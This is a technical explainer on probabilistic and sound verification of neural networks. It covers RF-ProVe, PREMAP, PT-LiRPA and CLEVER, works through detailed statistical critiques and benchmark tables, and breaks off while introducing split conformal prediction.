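The repeated cuts of ε-ProVe in effect grow one deep decision tree, with many tiny pieces near every boundary. To get a shorter list of larger boxes, Marzari, Bicego, Cicalese and Farinelli developed Random Forest Property Verifier (RF-ProVe), which grows many shallow trees and keeps only the pieces that look safe. They describe it in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026).

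### Trees and boxes

A decision tree sorts inputs with yes-or-no questions that each compare one input variable with a threshold. For the delivery robot, the first question might be whether the obstacle is less than 1.25 metres away. The second, asked only for near obstacles, might be whether the speed is above 1.25 metres per second. Each end point of the tree, called a leaf, contains the inputs that share one set of answers. Because each question bounds only one variable, every leaf is a box. The robot brakes too weakly only when both answers are yes, so the other two leaves are safe. Together they cover 87.5% of the domain, the same area that ε-ProVe covered with three boxes.

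A program learns the questions from labelled examples. At each step it picks the cut that most reduces the Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group in which a share p is safe. The impurity is zero if the group is all safe or all unsafe, and highest for an even mixture. The robot's whole domain has an impurity of 0.22. Cutting the distance at 1.25 metres reduces the average impurity of the two parts, weighted by size, to 0.125. Cutting the speed at 1.25 metres per second reduces it to 0.19, so the program cuts the distance first.

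A random forest is a collection of such trees, each trained on its own random resample of the examples, so the trees divide the domain differently. A second tree for the robot might split on speed first. Its slow leaf would then cover half the domain and overlap the first tree's far leaf. Forests normally classify a new input by a majority vote of the trees, but RF-ProVe uses the trees only to generate boxes.

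### The procedure

1. Draw m inputs at random from the domain and run the network to label each one safe or unsafe.
2. Train up to T trees on these inputs, each at most D cuts deep.
3. Collect the leaves that contain only safe training inputs.
4. Draw n = ln δ / ln R fresh inputs from each of these leaves, and discard the leaf if any of them is unsafe. As a shortcut, accept a leaf without this test if it already holds n training inputs.
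5. Remove any box that lies wholly inside another.
6. After each tree, estimate the recovered share from a separate random sample, and stop when it reaches the target.

In the main experiments, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues used 20,000 training inputs and trees five cuts deep. They set R to 99.5% and δ to 0.1%, which gives n = 1,379. A tree of this depth has up to 32 leaves, but at most 16 can be purely safe, because a cut between two safe leaves would serve no purpose. Five cuts can restrict at most five input variables, so if the network has eight, at least three keep their full range in every box. This makes the boxes large and fairly easy to read.

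### Why a box needs fresh inputs

Step 4 is necessary because a tree chooses its boxes to avoid the failures in its training sample. Suppose a network has one input, and its unsafe values form very thin stripes that take up 10% of every part of the range. A tester draws 10,000 inputs and looks for the longest stretch without a failure. There is an 86% chance that some stretch contains at least 59 safe inputs in a row. Wilks's formula would seem to give 95% confidence that at least 95% of that stretch is safe, even though 10% of it is unsafe. The tester chose the stretch because its samples contained no failures, so those samples are not evidence that it is safe. A fresh sample of 59 inputs from the same stretch would contain no failures only 0.2% of the time.

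A tester can therefore choose a box in any way, however biased, as long as the inputs that certify it come afterwards.

In one classical exception, the same sample both shapes a region and certifies it. Tukey (1947), in *Non-Parametric Estimation II. Statistically Equivalent Blocks and Tolerance Regions*, extended Wald's method of setting several limits in turn. A sample of n points divides the population into n + 1 blocks, and the shares of the population in these blocks behave like the shares between neighbouring sample points on a line. The blocks may be regions in many dimensions, but the tester has to fix the rule for cutting them before seeing the data.

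The robot's tester could use such a rule to find the same two boxes as the first tree. Before sampling, the tester decides to find the unsafe input with the greatest distance and put everything beyond it on the safe list. Among the remaining, nearer inputs, the tester will then find the unsafe one with the lowest speed and add everything slower to the list. Any unsafe inputs left on the list by the first cut form one block, and any left by the second form another. With two blocks left out, 93 sampled inputs are enough to state with 95% confidence that the unsafe inputs on the list make up at most 5% of the whole domain. The tester doesn't need a fresh sample, even though the failures determined both boundaries. But the limit is weak for a small box because it is a share of the whole domain.

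*Sequentially Determined Statistically Equivalent Blocks* (Fraser, 1951) relaxed the rule so that each cut can depend on the blocks already cut off. For example, if the farthest failure is at 1.24 metres, the tester can use that distance to decide whether to cut next by speed or by something else. *Nonparametric Tolerance Regions* (Fraser, 1953) also allowed a cut to remove a group of blocks, which a different type of cut can divide later.

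This resembles a decision tree, but the exception does not cover the trees in RF-ProVe. Under Fraser's rules, a cut may depend on where earlier cuts fell, but not on the positions of the sampled points it is about to divide. A program that minimizes Gini impurity chooses each cut using the positions and labels of those points.

### The shortcut and the effect of testing

The shortcut in step 4 therefore has no statistical justification, because it treats 1,379 training inputs as if the tester had drawn them after choosing the leaf. In another striped network with one input, 0.5% of every part of the range is unsafe. A sample of 20,000 training inputs has a 9% chance of containing 1,379 safe ones in a row along the range, but the chance that 1,379 fresh inputs from a given stretch are all safe is only 0.1%. Networks with more inputs have more boxes to choose from, although a shallow tree examines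 only some of them.

A leaf that holds 1,379 of the 20,000 training inputs takes up about 7% of the domain, so the shortcut leaves the largest boxes untested, and these can make up much of the recovered share. The shortcut also saves little computation. In the hardest experiment the final list had 136 boxes, and testing all of them with fresh inputs would take fewer than 190,000 runs of a small network.

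Marzari, Bicego and colleagues tested the method with and without step 4 on three control tasks. In Cartpole, a network with four inputs balances a pole on a moving cart. In Lunarlander, a network with eight inputs lands a spacecraft. In Dubinsrejoin, a network with eight inputs steers an aircraft into position near a lead aircraft. The property in each task is that the network chooses a particular action, such as pushing the cart left, so "unsafe" means choosing a different one. Without step 4, the program returned every purely safe leaf, however few training inputs it held.

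| Task | Step 4 | Boxes | Recovered share | Unsafe share of the result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | no | 19 | 75.48% | 0.39% | 2.6 s |
| Cartpole | yes | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunarlander | no | 190 | 76.33% | 3.54% | 20 s |
| Lunarlander | yes | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | no | 308 | 90.26% | 3.43% | 39 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | yes | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

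On the two harder tasks, the test in step 4 reduced the unsafe share by a factor of more than ten. It also shortened the lists, presumably because it removed many small leaves, which can look pure by chance. If 10% of a leaf were unsafe, 20 training inputs from it would still all be safe 12% of the time. On Cartpole, the test made little difference.

The experiment does not test step 4's shortcut on its own. But the unsafe share with step 4 was 0.3%, below the intended limit of 0.5%, so the shortcut evidently did little harm on these networks.

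### All the boxes together

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues calculate that a forest with up to 1,024 candidate boxes needs fewer than 1.5 million fresh inputs in all, or about 1,379 per box. This gives 99.9% confidence only for each box separately. If all 1,024 boxes were just over the unsafe limit, the test would have only a 36% chance of rejecting every one. The sample-size formula in ε-ProVe's theorem requires 2,761 inputs per box, or 2.8 million in total, for 99.9% confidence in all the boxes at once. For 32,000 boxes, the largest number they consider, it requires 3,448 inputs per box.

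As with ε-ProVe, the number in this formula has to be the number of tests. RF-ProVe tests each leaf only once, so the tester can work out a maximum before starting. With trees five cuts deep, this maximum is 16 times the number of trees.

When boxes overlap, their union can also exceed the limit even if each box is within it. For example, a large safe box might have a thin unsafe slab attached to each side. Each box on the list consists of the safe box and one slab, and the slab makes up 0.5% of it, so every listed box is within the limit. The union includes all the slabs but only one copy of the safe box, so a larger fraction of it is unsafe. With two inputs, the safe box has four sides, and the union of the four listed boxes is 2.0% unsafe. With eight inputs, it has 16 sides, and the union is 7.4% unsafe.

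The main theorem about RF-ProVe nevertheless applies the 0.5% limit to the union. Its proof adds the volumes of the boxes as if none overlapped. The correct limit is 0.5% multiplied by the average number of boxes that contain each point of the union. If that average is three, the limit is 1.5%.

The tester can avoid all these difficulties by testing the union once at the end. The test draws fresh inputs from the whole domain, keeps those that fall in at least one box, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound from the number of failures. If 0.3% of the inputs it keeps fail, as in the experiments, about 11,000 of them are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that less than 0.5% of the union is unsafe. The result does not depend on how many boxes there are, how they overlap or how the program chose them.

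### The training sample that the theorem requires

The theorem also guarantees a minimum recovered share, with the same formula as ε-ProVe's. For this, the training sample has to include at least n inputs from every smallest box within the safe set. If the domain's sides have length 1, the smallest boxes have sides of length ξ, and the network has N inputs, the requirement is

m > n·α / ξ^N,

where α is a safety factor above 1. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues set ξ to 2^(−D), which is 1/32 for trees five cuts deep. Even without the safety factor, the training sample would have to contain 1.4 million inputs for a network with two inputs, 1.4 billion for one with four and 1.5 quadrillion for one with eight. They used 20,000 in every case.

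A coarser grid does not help much. Even with ξ at one third, the largest value the theorem allows, the guarantee requires about 37,000 training inputs for three network inputs and 9 million for eight. With two network inputs, 20,000 training inputs are enough, but the guaranteed share is then only 11%. The proof also assumes that every leaf is purely safe or purely unsafe. This may not hold, because the trees stop after five cuts, and separating one smallest box from the rest of an eight-input domain can take eight or more.

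As with ε-ProVe, the recovered shares are therefore measurements, not guarantees. They are also slightly optimistic, because the program stops at the first estimate that reaches the target. When the share is near 90%, an estimate from 10,000 test inputs has a random error of at least 0.3 percentage points. The measurements show that the method can work with far less data than the theorem requires. On synthetic problems with 2 to 30 input variables, it recovered more than 75% of the safe set from 20,000 training inputs, with an unsafe share below the test's 5% limit.

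### Proving the regions safe

A sound method returns only regions that it has proved safe. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that replaces the curved parts of a network with straight lines.

The networks in these experiments consist of ReLU nodes, which output the incoming value if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the incoming value z can range from −1 to 3, for example, the output always lies between zero and the line 0.75z + 0.75. PREMAP replaces every node whose incoming value can have either sign with linear bounds like these, and works backwards from the output to the inputs. This gives a lower bound on the margin that is a linear function of the inputs.

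For the delivery robot, this function might be 0.2 × (distance − speed). Every input whose distance in metres is at least its speed in metres per second is then provably safe. This region covers 75% of the domain, while 87.5% of the domain is actually safe. Its slanted edge makes it a polytope, a shape with flat sides at any angle, rather than a box.

To recover more of the safe set, PREMAP cuts the domain in two and repeats the calculation on each part. The incoming values have narrower ranges in each part, so the lines fit more closely. PREMAP always cuts the part with the most safe volume still unproved. It estimates that volume from random samples, but a bad estimate makes the search less efficient and cannot put an unsafe input on the list.

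PREMAP can split either the range of an input or the domain of a single node at its bend. Splitting inputs is usually better for small controllers. In one Dubinsrejoin test, splitting inputs needed two polytopes, while splitting at nodes needed 226 and recovered less. For images with hundreds of pixels, splitting at nodes is more practical.

### Results against exact, sound and sampled methods

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with PREMAP, ε-ProVe and an exact method published by Matoba and Fleuret in 2020. They added a fourth task, VCAS, in which small networks advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The target was to recover 90% of the safe set for VCAS and Dubinsrejoin and 75% for the other two.

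| Task | Method | Pieces | Recovered share | Unsafe share of the result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0 | 32 s |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
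| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85 s |
| Lunarlander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe had the shortest list on the three control tasks and tied with PREMAP on VCAS. It was slower than ε-ProVe on Cartpole and Lunarlander. On Dubinsrejoin, ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before reaching the target.

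The piece counts are not strictly comparable. The paper treats all four methods as returning boxes, but PREMAP returns polytopes, which can follow a slanted boundary more closely but are harder to read. RF-ProVe can also cover an awkward shape with fewer pieces because its boxes can overlap, whereas PREMAP's pieces must be disjoint.

PREMAP may also have stopped early on Dubinsrejoin. Each iteration adds one polytope, and Zhang and colleagues limited their runs to 1,000 iterations, so its 1,002 polytopes suggest that it reached a similar limit. In their experiments on the same domain, PREMAP met a target of 75% with 677 polytopes in 590 seconds. The next 325 polytopes added less than four percentage points, so reaching 90% would probably take more than 1,000 more. RF-ProVe therefore does have an advantage on this task, but it comes with an unsafe share of 0.3%.

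Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, present PREMAP2, a newer version of the sound method that is much faster when it cuts at nodes. It chooses nodes better and draws extra samples when a part has too few. PREMAP2 recovered 75% of the safe set for Lunarlander in 30 seconds, whereas the original recovered 49% in ten minutes. The original is still the better choice for the Dubinsrejoin controller. On a narrower domain, it recovered 75% in about three minutes by cutting inputs, while PREMAP2 recovered only 46.5% in ten minutes.

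Björklund and colleagues designed PREMAP2 mainly for larger networks, including image classifiers under a patch attack, in which an attacker can change every pixel in a small rectangle to any colour. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, PREMAP2 recovered 90% of the safe set within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for the original. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues did not test RF-ProVe on images, because they consider regions of pixel values less meaningful for safety. Its shallow trees would also restrict few of a patch's colour values. Even a three-by-three-pixel patch has 27, and a leaf five cuts deep would restrict at most five of them.

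## Using sampled ranges inside a formal verifier

A sound verifier often ends without an answer because the ranges it calculates for a large network are too wide to prove anything. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which replaces those ranges with narrower ones taken from random samples and leaves the rest of the verifier unchanged. PT-LiRPA uses Wilks's formula for a harder task than certifying most of a box, since a verifier needs the most extreme value each neuron can take.

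### Carrying lines through a network

These verifiers use linear relaxation, the technique PREMAP uses to find safe regions. The best-known version is CROWN, which the paper explains on a toy network with two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3. The first two neurons compute 2x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ + 4x₂, which become a₁ and a₂ after a ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The next two neurons compute 4a₁ − 2a₂ and 2a₁ + a₂, which become b₁ and b₂ after another ReLU. The output is −2b₁ + b₂, and its true range is −33 to 18.9.

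Interval arithmetic, which calculates ranges layer by layer, gives b₁ a range of 0 to 28 and b₂ a range of 0 to 32, so the output lies between −56 and 32. The lower bound is loose because it combines the worst value of every neuron, and no single input produces them all.

CROWN keeps track of how the neurons depend on one another. The third neuron, z = 4a₁ − 2a₂, has an interval range of −36 to 28. Over that range its ReLU never rises above the straight line through (−36, 0) and (28, 28), so b₁ is at most 0.4375z + 15.75. The fourth neuron is never negative, so b₂ equals 2a₁ + a₂ exactly. Substituting both into the output gives

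output ≥ −1.5a₁ + 2.75a₂ − 31.5.

The same step on the first layer replaces a₁ with its upper line and a₂ with zero:

output ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.9.

This expression is lowest at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, where it equals −42. A similar calculation gives an upper bound of 24.3. CROWN could not prove in one pass that the output stays above −40, although this is true. The verifier would have to split the problem into cases, a process called branch and bound.

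Narrower neuron ranges would also give closer lines, but finding the exact range of a neuron deep in a network is NP-hard, like verification itself.

### Ranges from samples

PT-LiRPA draws inputs at random from the box, runs the network on them and records the smallest and largest value at each neuron. It then widens this range at each end by a margin calculated from the gaps between the most extreme values. The table compares the results for the toy network with the true ranges.

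| Neuron | True range | Interval arithmetic | 10,000 samples | Samples plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + x₂ | −5 to 7 | −5 to 7 | −4.96 to 6.97 | −5.02 to 6.99 |
| −3x₁ + 4x₂ | −10 to 18 | −10 to 18 | −9.91 to 17.98 | −10.00 to 18.10 |
| 4a₁ − 2a₂ | −36 to 22 | −36 to 28 | −35.96 to 21.9 | −36.21 to 22.28 |
| 2a₁ + a₂ | 0 to 20 | 0 to 32 | 0 to 19.91 | 0 to 19.92 |

With the ranges in the last column, CROWN's lower bound rises from −42 to −34.9, while the upper bound stays at 24.3. Nearly all the improvement comes from the third neuron, whose upper limit falls from 28 to about 22. The true ranges would give a lower bound of −34.6, so sampling provides most of the improvement that better ranges could.

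Two of the four ranges are too narrow even with the margin. The first neuron can reach 7 and the fourth can reach 20, each just above the upper limit of its range. The final bounds are still correct because the straight lines leave enough slack to cover these small errors.

Some errors can be much larger. If every sampled value of a neuron is negative, the verifier treats its ReLU output as always zero and drops the neuron from the calculation. An input outside the sample might give that neuron a large positive value.

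### What the covered fraction adds

Marzari and colleagues first derive a guarantee from Wilks's formula. It states that, with confidence 1 − δ, the linear bound holds for at least a fraction R of the box. They divide the permitted failures equally among the network's m neurons and draw a separate sample for each one, of size

n ≥ ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m).

This is the one-sided formula, but each range has two estimated ends, so the two-sided formula applies. If λ is n times the share that a single range may miss, the chance that the range misses more than that share is about (1 + λ)e^(−λ), not e^(−λ). A sample sized for 99% confidence with the one-sided formula actually gives 94.4% for one neuron.

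The toy example also uses too few samples. According to the paper, 10,000 are enough for R = 99.9% at 99% confidence, but with four neurons its formula requires about 24,000 per neuron, and the two-sided correction raises this to about 33,000.

The published algorithm also departs from the theorem by using one sample for all the neurons. Wald and Tukey's block counting covers this case. Each neuron's two limits leave out at most two blocks, so m neurons leave out at most 2m, regardless of how their values depend on one another. For the toy network, 16,000 shared samples are enough for the stated guarantee, and 10,000 give about 78% confidence. Block counting reduces the number of samples far more for large networks. With 1,024 neurons, it requires about 2.2 million samples, while the paper's formula requires about 12 billion in total.

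Even the corrected guarantee has little use. If the linear bound is positive throughout the box, the tester may conclude that at least a fraction R of the box is safe. A zero-failure test on the network's output supports the same conclusion without any relaxation, and it takes 4,603 samples for R = 99.9% at 99% confidence. A verifier is worth the extra computation only if it can exclude every failure, which requires the sampled ranges to contain the true extremes.

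### How far a sample falls short

A sampled range can cover almost every input and still be much narrower than the true range. Suppose a neuron adds up the 784 pixels of a small image with equal weights, and each pixel may change by up to ε. The sum can change by as much as 784ε in either direction, and an attacker can reach the upper limit by brightening every pixel by ε. Random changes mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only about 16ε. The largest of 350,000 random sums is typically about 75ε, a tenth of the true maximum. Yet by the two-sided formula, the sampled range covers at least 99.998% of the box with 99% confidence.

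The shortfall depends heavily on the number of inputs. With two inputs, as in the toy network, 10,000 samples come close to every extreme. With 16 equally weighted inputs, 350,000 samples reach about 62% of the true maximum.

The sampled range can also almost stop changing as the sample grows while it is still far from the true range. Marzari and colleagues chose 350,000 samples because the ranges in one large network, in a test with 16 inputs, had almost stopped changing by then. For the 784-pixel neuron, going from 300,000 to 350,000 samples raises the expected sample maximum by about 0.5ε, but leaves it more than 700ε below the true maximum.

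Pepelyshev, Kornikov and Zhigljavsky (2017), in *Statistical estimation in global random search algorithms in case of large dimensions*, show the same effect with a function that returns the first coordinate of a point in a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1. Its true minimum is −1. The lowest of 1,000 random values was −0.6435, and the lowest of 100,000 was −0.7437. The second-lowest of the 100,000 was −0.7389, so the lowest two values were about fifty times closer to each other than to the minimum.

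If the neuron's value has a known Lipschitz constant L, we can bound the gap between the sampled minimum and the true one, because any sample within Δ/L of the minimum point gives a value within Δ of the minimum. PT-LiRPA's theorem counts the full volume of the ball of radius Δ/L around that point. For a box with sides of length 1, L = 1 and Δ = 0.1, it requires about 150 samples for two inputs at 99% confidence, and about 18 billion for ten. These figures are too low when the minimum is at a corner of the box, because only 1/2^d of the ball then lies inside a box with d inputs. This is the case for any first-layer neuron whose weights are all nonzero. With ten inputs, the requirement rises to about 18 trillion samples.

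### Estimating the extremes

PT-LiRPA relies on a result that Laurens de Haan published in 1981 for estimating a function's minimum from random samples. The result comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in a sample. Testers also use this theory to forecast rare failures of language models.

Suppose that, close to the minimum, the share of inputs whose values lie within t of it is proportional to t^α. The exponent α is called the tail index. At the bottom of a smooth bowl with k inputs, α is k/2. Write Y₁ for the lowest sampled value and Y₂ for the second-lowest. As the sample grows, the probability that Y₁ is no more than x times the gap Y₂ − Y₁ above the true minimum approaches (x/(1 + x))^α. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for x gives a lower limit for the minimum:

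Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−1/α) − 1).

*Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics* (De Carvalho, 2011) gives a proof and tests the formula on six functions with two inputs. For one function, whose true minimum is 0, the lowest of 10,000 samples averaged 0.005. The lower limit averaged −0.04 at 90% confidence and −0.50 at 99%. The limit is much lower at 99% because the margin grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. When α is 1, the margin is 9 gaps wide at 90% confidence and 99 at 99%.

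De Haan's result is for uniform sampling and a function with a single minimum point, according to a review of *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points*. The formula also holds only in the limit of large samples, and with many inputs the sample would have to be enormous before it applied. ReLU networks add another difficulty because their output has kinks. Marzari and colleagues propose splitting the box into pieces on which the network is linear, and report that this discards less than 5% of samples on average.

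PT-LiRPA estimates the tail index from the sample:

a = ln ν / ln((Y_ν − Y₃) / (Y₃ − Y₂)).

Here Y_ν is the sample value of rank ν, and the paper sets ν to n^0.85. For 350,000 samples, ν is about 51,600, so Y_ν is at about the 15th percentile of the sample, which is hardly in the tail.

The paper's margin uses the exponent −a, but it should use −1/a, because a estimates α and de Haan's formula has −1/α. Marzari's thesis repeats the error. Even with a perfect estimate of α, the actual confidence at each end of the range would be (1 − p)^(α²) instead of 1 − p. At p = 1%, that is 99% if α is 1, 91% if α is 3 and 37% if α is 10.

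In the 20-dimensional example, the true tail index is 10.5, but the formula for a gives about 2.2 because 100,000 samples are far too few to reveal how the tail behaves. At p = 1%, the printed formula then gives a lower limit of −0.956, which is above the true minimum of −1. With the exponent −1/a, the limit is about −1.81, which is correct but useless because the function cannot go below −1.

### The confidence for a whole network

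Each range has two ends, and each end may fail with probability p. By the union bound, all the ranges in a network with m neurons are correct with confidence at least 1 − 2mp. For 99% confidence in a layer of 1,024 neurons, p can be at most about 5 in a million.

Marzari and colleagues tested how the choice of p affects PT-LiRPA's bounds on a network for recognizing handwritten digits, with 1,024 neurons per layer. They compared these bounds with those from α-CROWN, a newer version of CROWN that adjusts its lines to tighten the final bound. PT-LiRPA's bounds were closer to the exact ones when 1 − p was 0.995 or lower. Above that, they were looser than α-CROWN's, which are guaranteed to hold.

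At 1 − p = 0.995, 2mp is already more than 10, so the union bound guarantees nothing. It guarantees something only when 1 − p is above 0.9995. Therefore, no choice of p on this network gives both a meaningful guarantee and an advantage over α-CROWN. The paper states that the main experiments met 1 − 2mp ≥ 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with this test. Elsewhere it treats p = 0.01 for each neuron as 99% confidence in the final result, and the experiments may have used that value.

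The printed formula can also set the upper limit for the 784-pixel neuron too low or too high. With typical gaps between the neuron's highest sampled values, the formula at p = 1% raises the limit from 75ε to about 176ε, less than a quarter of the true maximum of 784ε. At p = 5 in a million, it raises the limit to more than 200,000ε. A verifier could then use interval arithmetic instead, which gives the exact maximum.

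Interval arithmetic is exact for every first-layer neuron because each is a weighted sum of the inputs. Sampling can only make these ranges worse, so a verifier should use it only for later layers. In a network with a single hidden layer, sampled ranges can tighten the bound only by being narrower than the true ranges.

Branch and bound weakens the guarantee further. The program draws new samples and estimates new ranges for every case it creates, but the stated confidence covers only one set of ranges. If the final answer depends on 100 cases, the union bound on the error is 200mp. As in ε-ProVe, the bound should include every estimate that could have gone wrong.

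### An estimate of a bound

Researchers had argued over a similar use of extreme value theory in 2018. CLEVER, a robustness score from that year, estimates how far an attacker must change an input to alter a network's answer. It samples the network's gradients near the input and uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope. Dividing the network's margin by the true steepest slope gives a distance within which the answer cannot change. If the margin is 0.8 and the true slope is 4, the safe distance is 0.2. But if the estimate from the sampled gradients is 2, the score is 0.4, and an attacker may succeed with a much smaller change.

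Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A successful attack gives an upper limit on the change needed to fool a network, but a security guarantee requires a lower limit. Goodfellow showed that CLEVER can fail to provide one when a network's gradients are masked, meaning that they give little information about where the network fails.

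*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the score uses gradients at many randomly perturbed images, so some of these images are likely to fall outside a small region where gradients are masked. The score also uses gradients computed before the network's final squashing function, which can flatten them. The paper acknowledges that networks with non-differentiable layers need separate treatment. For example, if a network first rounds its inputs to a few levels, its output is constant except at sudden jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

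The reply gives reason to think an underestimate is less likely in ordinary networks, but Goodfellow's distinction still holds. It also applies to PT-LiRPA, which builds a proof on estimated ranges, so the proof is only as reliable as the worst of those estimates.

### Two other ways to add probability

*PROVEN* (2018) applies probability at a later stage. It keeps the certain ranges and the linear bounds of a verifier such as CROWN, then computes how often a random input would bring the bound below zero. In the toy network, CROWN's lower bound of −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.9 falls below −41.3 for only 1% of uniformly drawn inputs. At least 99% of inputs therefore give an output above −41.3, while the bound that holds for all inputs is −42. The calculation uses the known distribution of the inputs, so it doesn't need to allow for an unlucky sample. But the guarantee covers only a share of random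 inputs, and an attacker may choose one from the remaining 1%.

Randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, gives a stronger guarantee. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result of the vote. The only uncertainty comes from estimating the vote shares from a finite number of copies, and a binomial bound covers it. The guarantee applies only to the voting procedure, so the original network may still fail on the same input.

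PT-LiRPA is meant to cover every input to the original network, so it attempts more than either method.

### Larger certified changes

Marzari and colleagues compared the largest change to each pixel that each method could certify on ten images per network. The table gives the average for five of the seven networks. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR contains small colour photographs.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
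|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA certified changes up to 3.62 times as large as CROWN's, 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's and 2.26 times as large as randomized smoothing's. However, it barely beat PROVEN on the two-layer MNIST network, and randomized smoothing did better than PT-LiRPA on the seven-layer CIFAR network. PROVEN's certified change was 56% larger than CROWN's on the MNIST network but only 5% larger on the CIFAR network, presumably because PROVEN's worst-case ranges become very loose in deep networks. PT-LiRPA's certified changes were 1.4 to 1.9 times as large as those of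 newer verifiers, including α-CROWN.

Ten images is a small sample, and the results vary widely. For the four-layer network, the average was 0.055 and the standard deviation was 0.040. The comparison with PROVEN is also indirect, because the researchers had to copy its results from the original paper.

A larger certified change is an improvement only if the certificate is true, and ranges that are too narrow also make the certified change larger. One test checked for this on a single image and the two-layer MNIST network, using an exact solver to calculate the true range of each of the ten outputs. PT-LiRPA's bounds contained all ten ranges and were tighter than α-CROWN's. This suggests that the slack in the lines can make up for errors in the ranges, at least on a small network with p at 1%. It does not show how often the slack would be enough at the edge of the larger regions in the table.

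Sampling took less than half a second per network. The complete calculation took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as CROWN's, because certifying a larger change requires a longer search.

### Competition problems

The researchers also tested PT-LiRPA inside α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on problems from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Besides the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, they used TllVerifyBench, whose networks have two inputs, and two sets of image problems. One image set altered brightness across the picture, and the other used large networks with many layers.

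| Problem set | α,β-CROWN: safe / unsafe / unresolved | Time | With PT-LiRPA: safe / unsafe / unresolved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 42 / 3 / 0 | 26 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 16 s |
| TllVerifyBench | 15 / 17 / 0 | 90 s | 15 / 17 / 0 | 92 s |
| CIFAR bias field | 69 / 1 / 2 | 1,554 s | 71 / 1 / 0 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 15 / 3 / 6 | 1,430 s | 21 / 3 / 0 | 426 s |

PT-LiRPA resolved all eight remaining problems and cut the time on the image problems by about 70%. The paper describes the loss of confidence as 0.01%, but its stated confidence of 99% gives up 1%. On the bias field network, which has about 45,000 nodes, even 99% confidence would require p to be about one in nine million.

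All eight new answers were "safe". A correct method would return this if the properties hold, but ranges that are too narrow would also tend to produce it. The agreement on the other problems is weak evidence against the second explanation, because the network really is safe in 141 of them and a false certificate was possible only in the 24 unsafe ones. PT-LiRPA gave no false certificates on those 24, but even if they were a random sample of unsafe problems, this would show at 95% confidence only that the rate of false certificates on such problems is below 12%.

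The 24 problems may also have been easy to classify. The program starts with a gradient attack, and if the attack finds a failure, the program returns "unsafe" without using the sampled ranges. A harder test would use networks with failures that gradient attacks miss but an exact solver can find. For the eight new answers, α,β-CROWN could run again without its limits of 200 and 300 seconds per problem. Any proof it completed would replace the estimate, and any counterexample would show that the sampled ranges had missed something important.

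## Setting a model's error limits from held-out data

In the tests described so far, a random number generator supplied the inputs and a formula decided whether each output was acceptable. For many models, no such formula exists, and only a person or an instrument can determine the right answer, such as whether a picture shows a polyp or how far away an obstacle is. The population then consists of real cases with known answers, and the tolerance limit is a bound on the model's error.

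### Turning errors into a threshold

Suppose the delivery robot has a second network, which estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from a camera picture. On 1,000 separate trips, a laser scanner measures the true distance. The developers keep these cases out of training and use them as a calibration set. The method is called split conformal prediction, because it splits the data between training and calibration:

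1. Choose a score that is higher when an answer fits the model's output worse. Here it is the difference between an answer and the network's estimate, in metres.
2. Compute the score of the true answer in each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort the scores and take as the threshold the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable miss rate.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

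With n = 1,000 and α = 10%, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If the threshold is 0.30 m and the network estimates 1.80 m, the output is the interval from 1.50 to 2.10 m.

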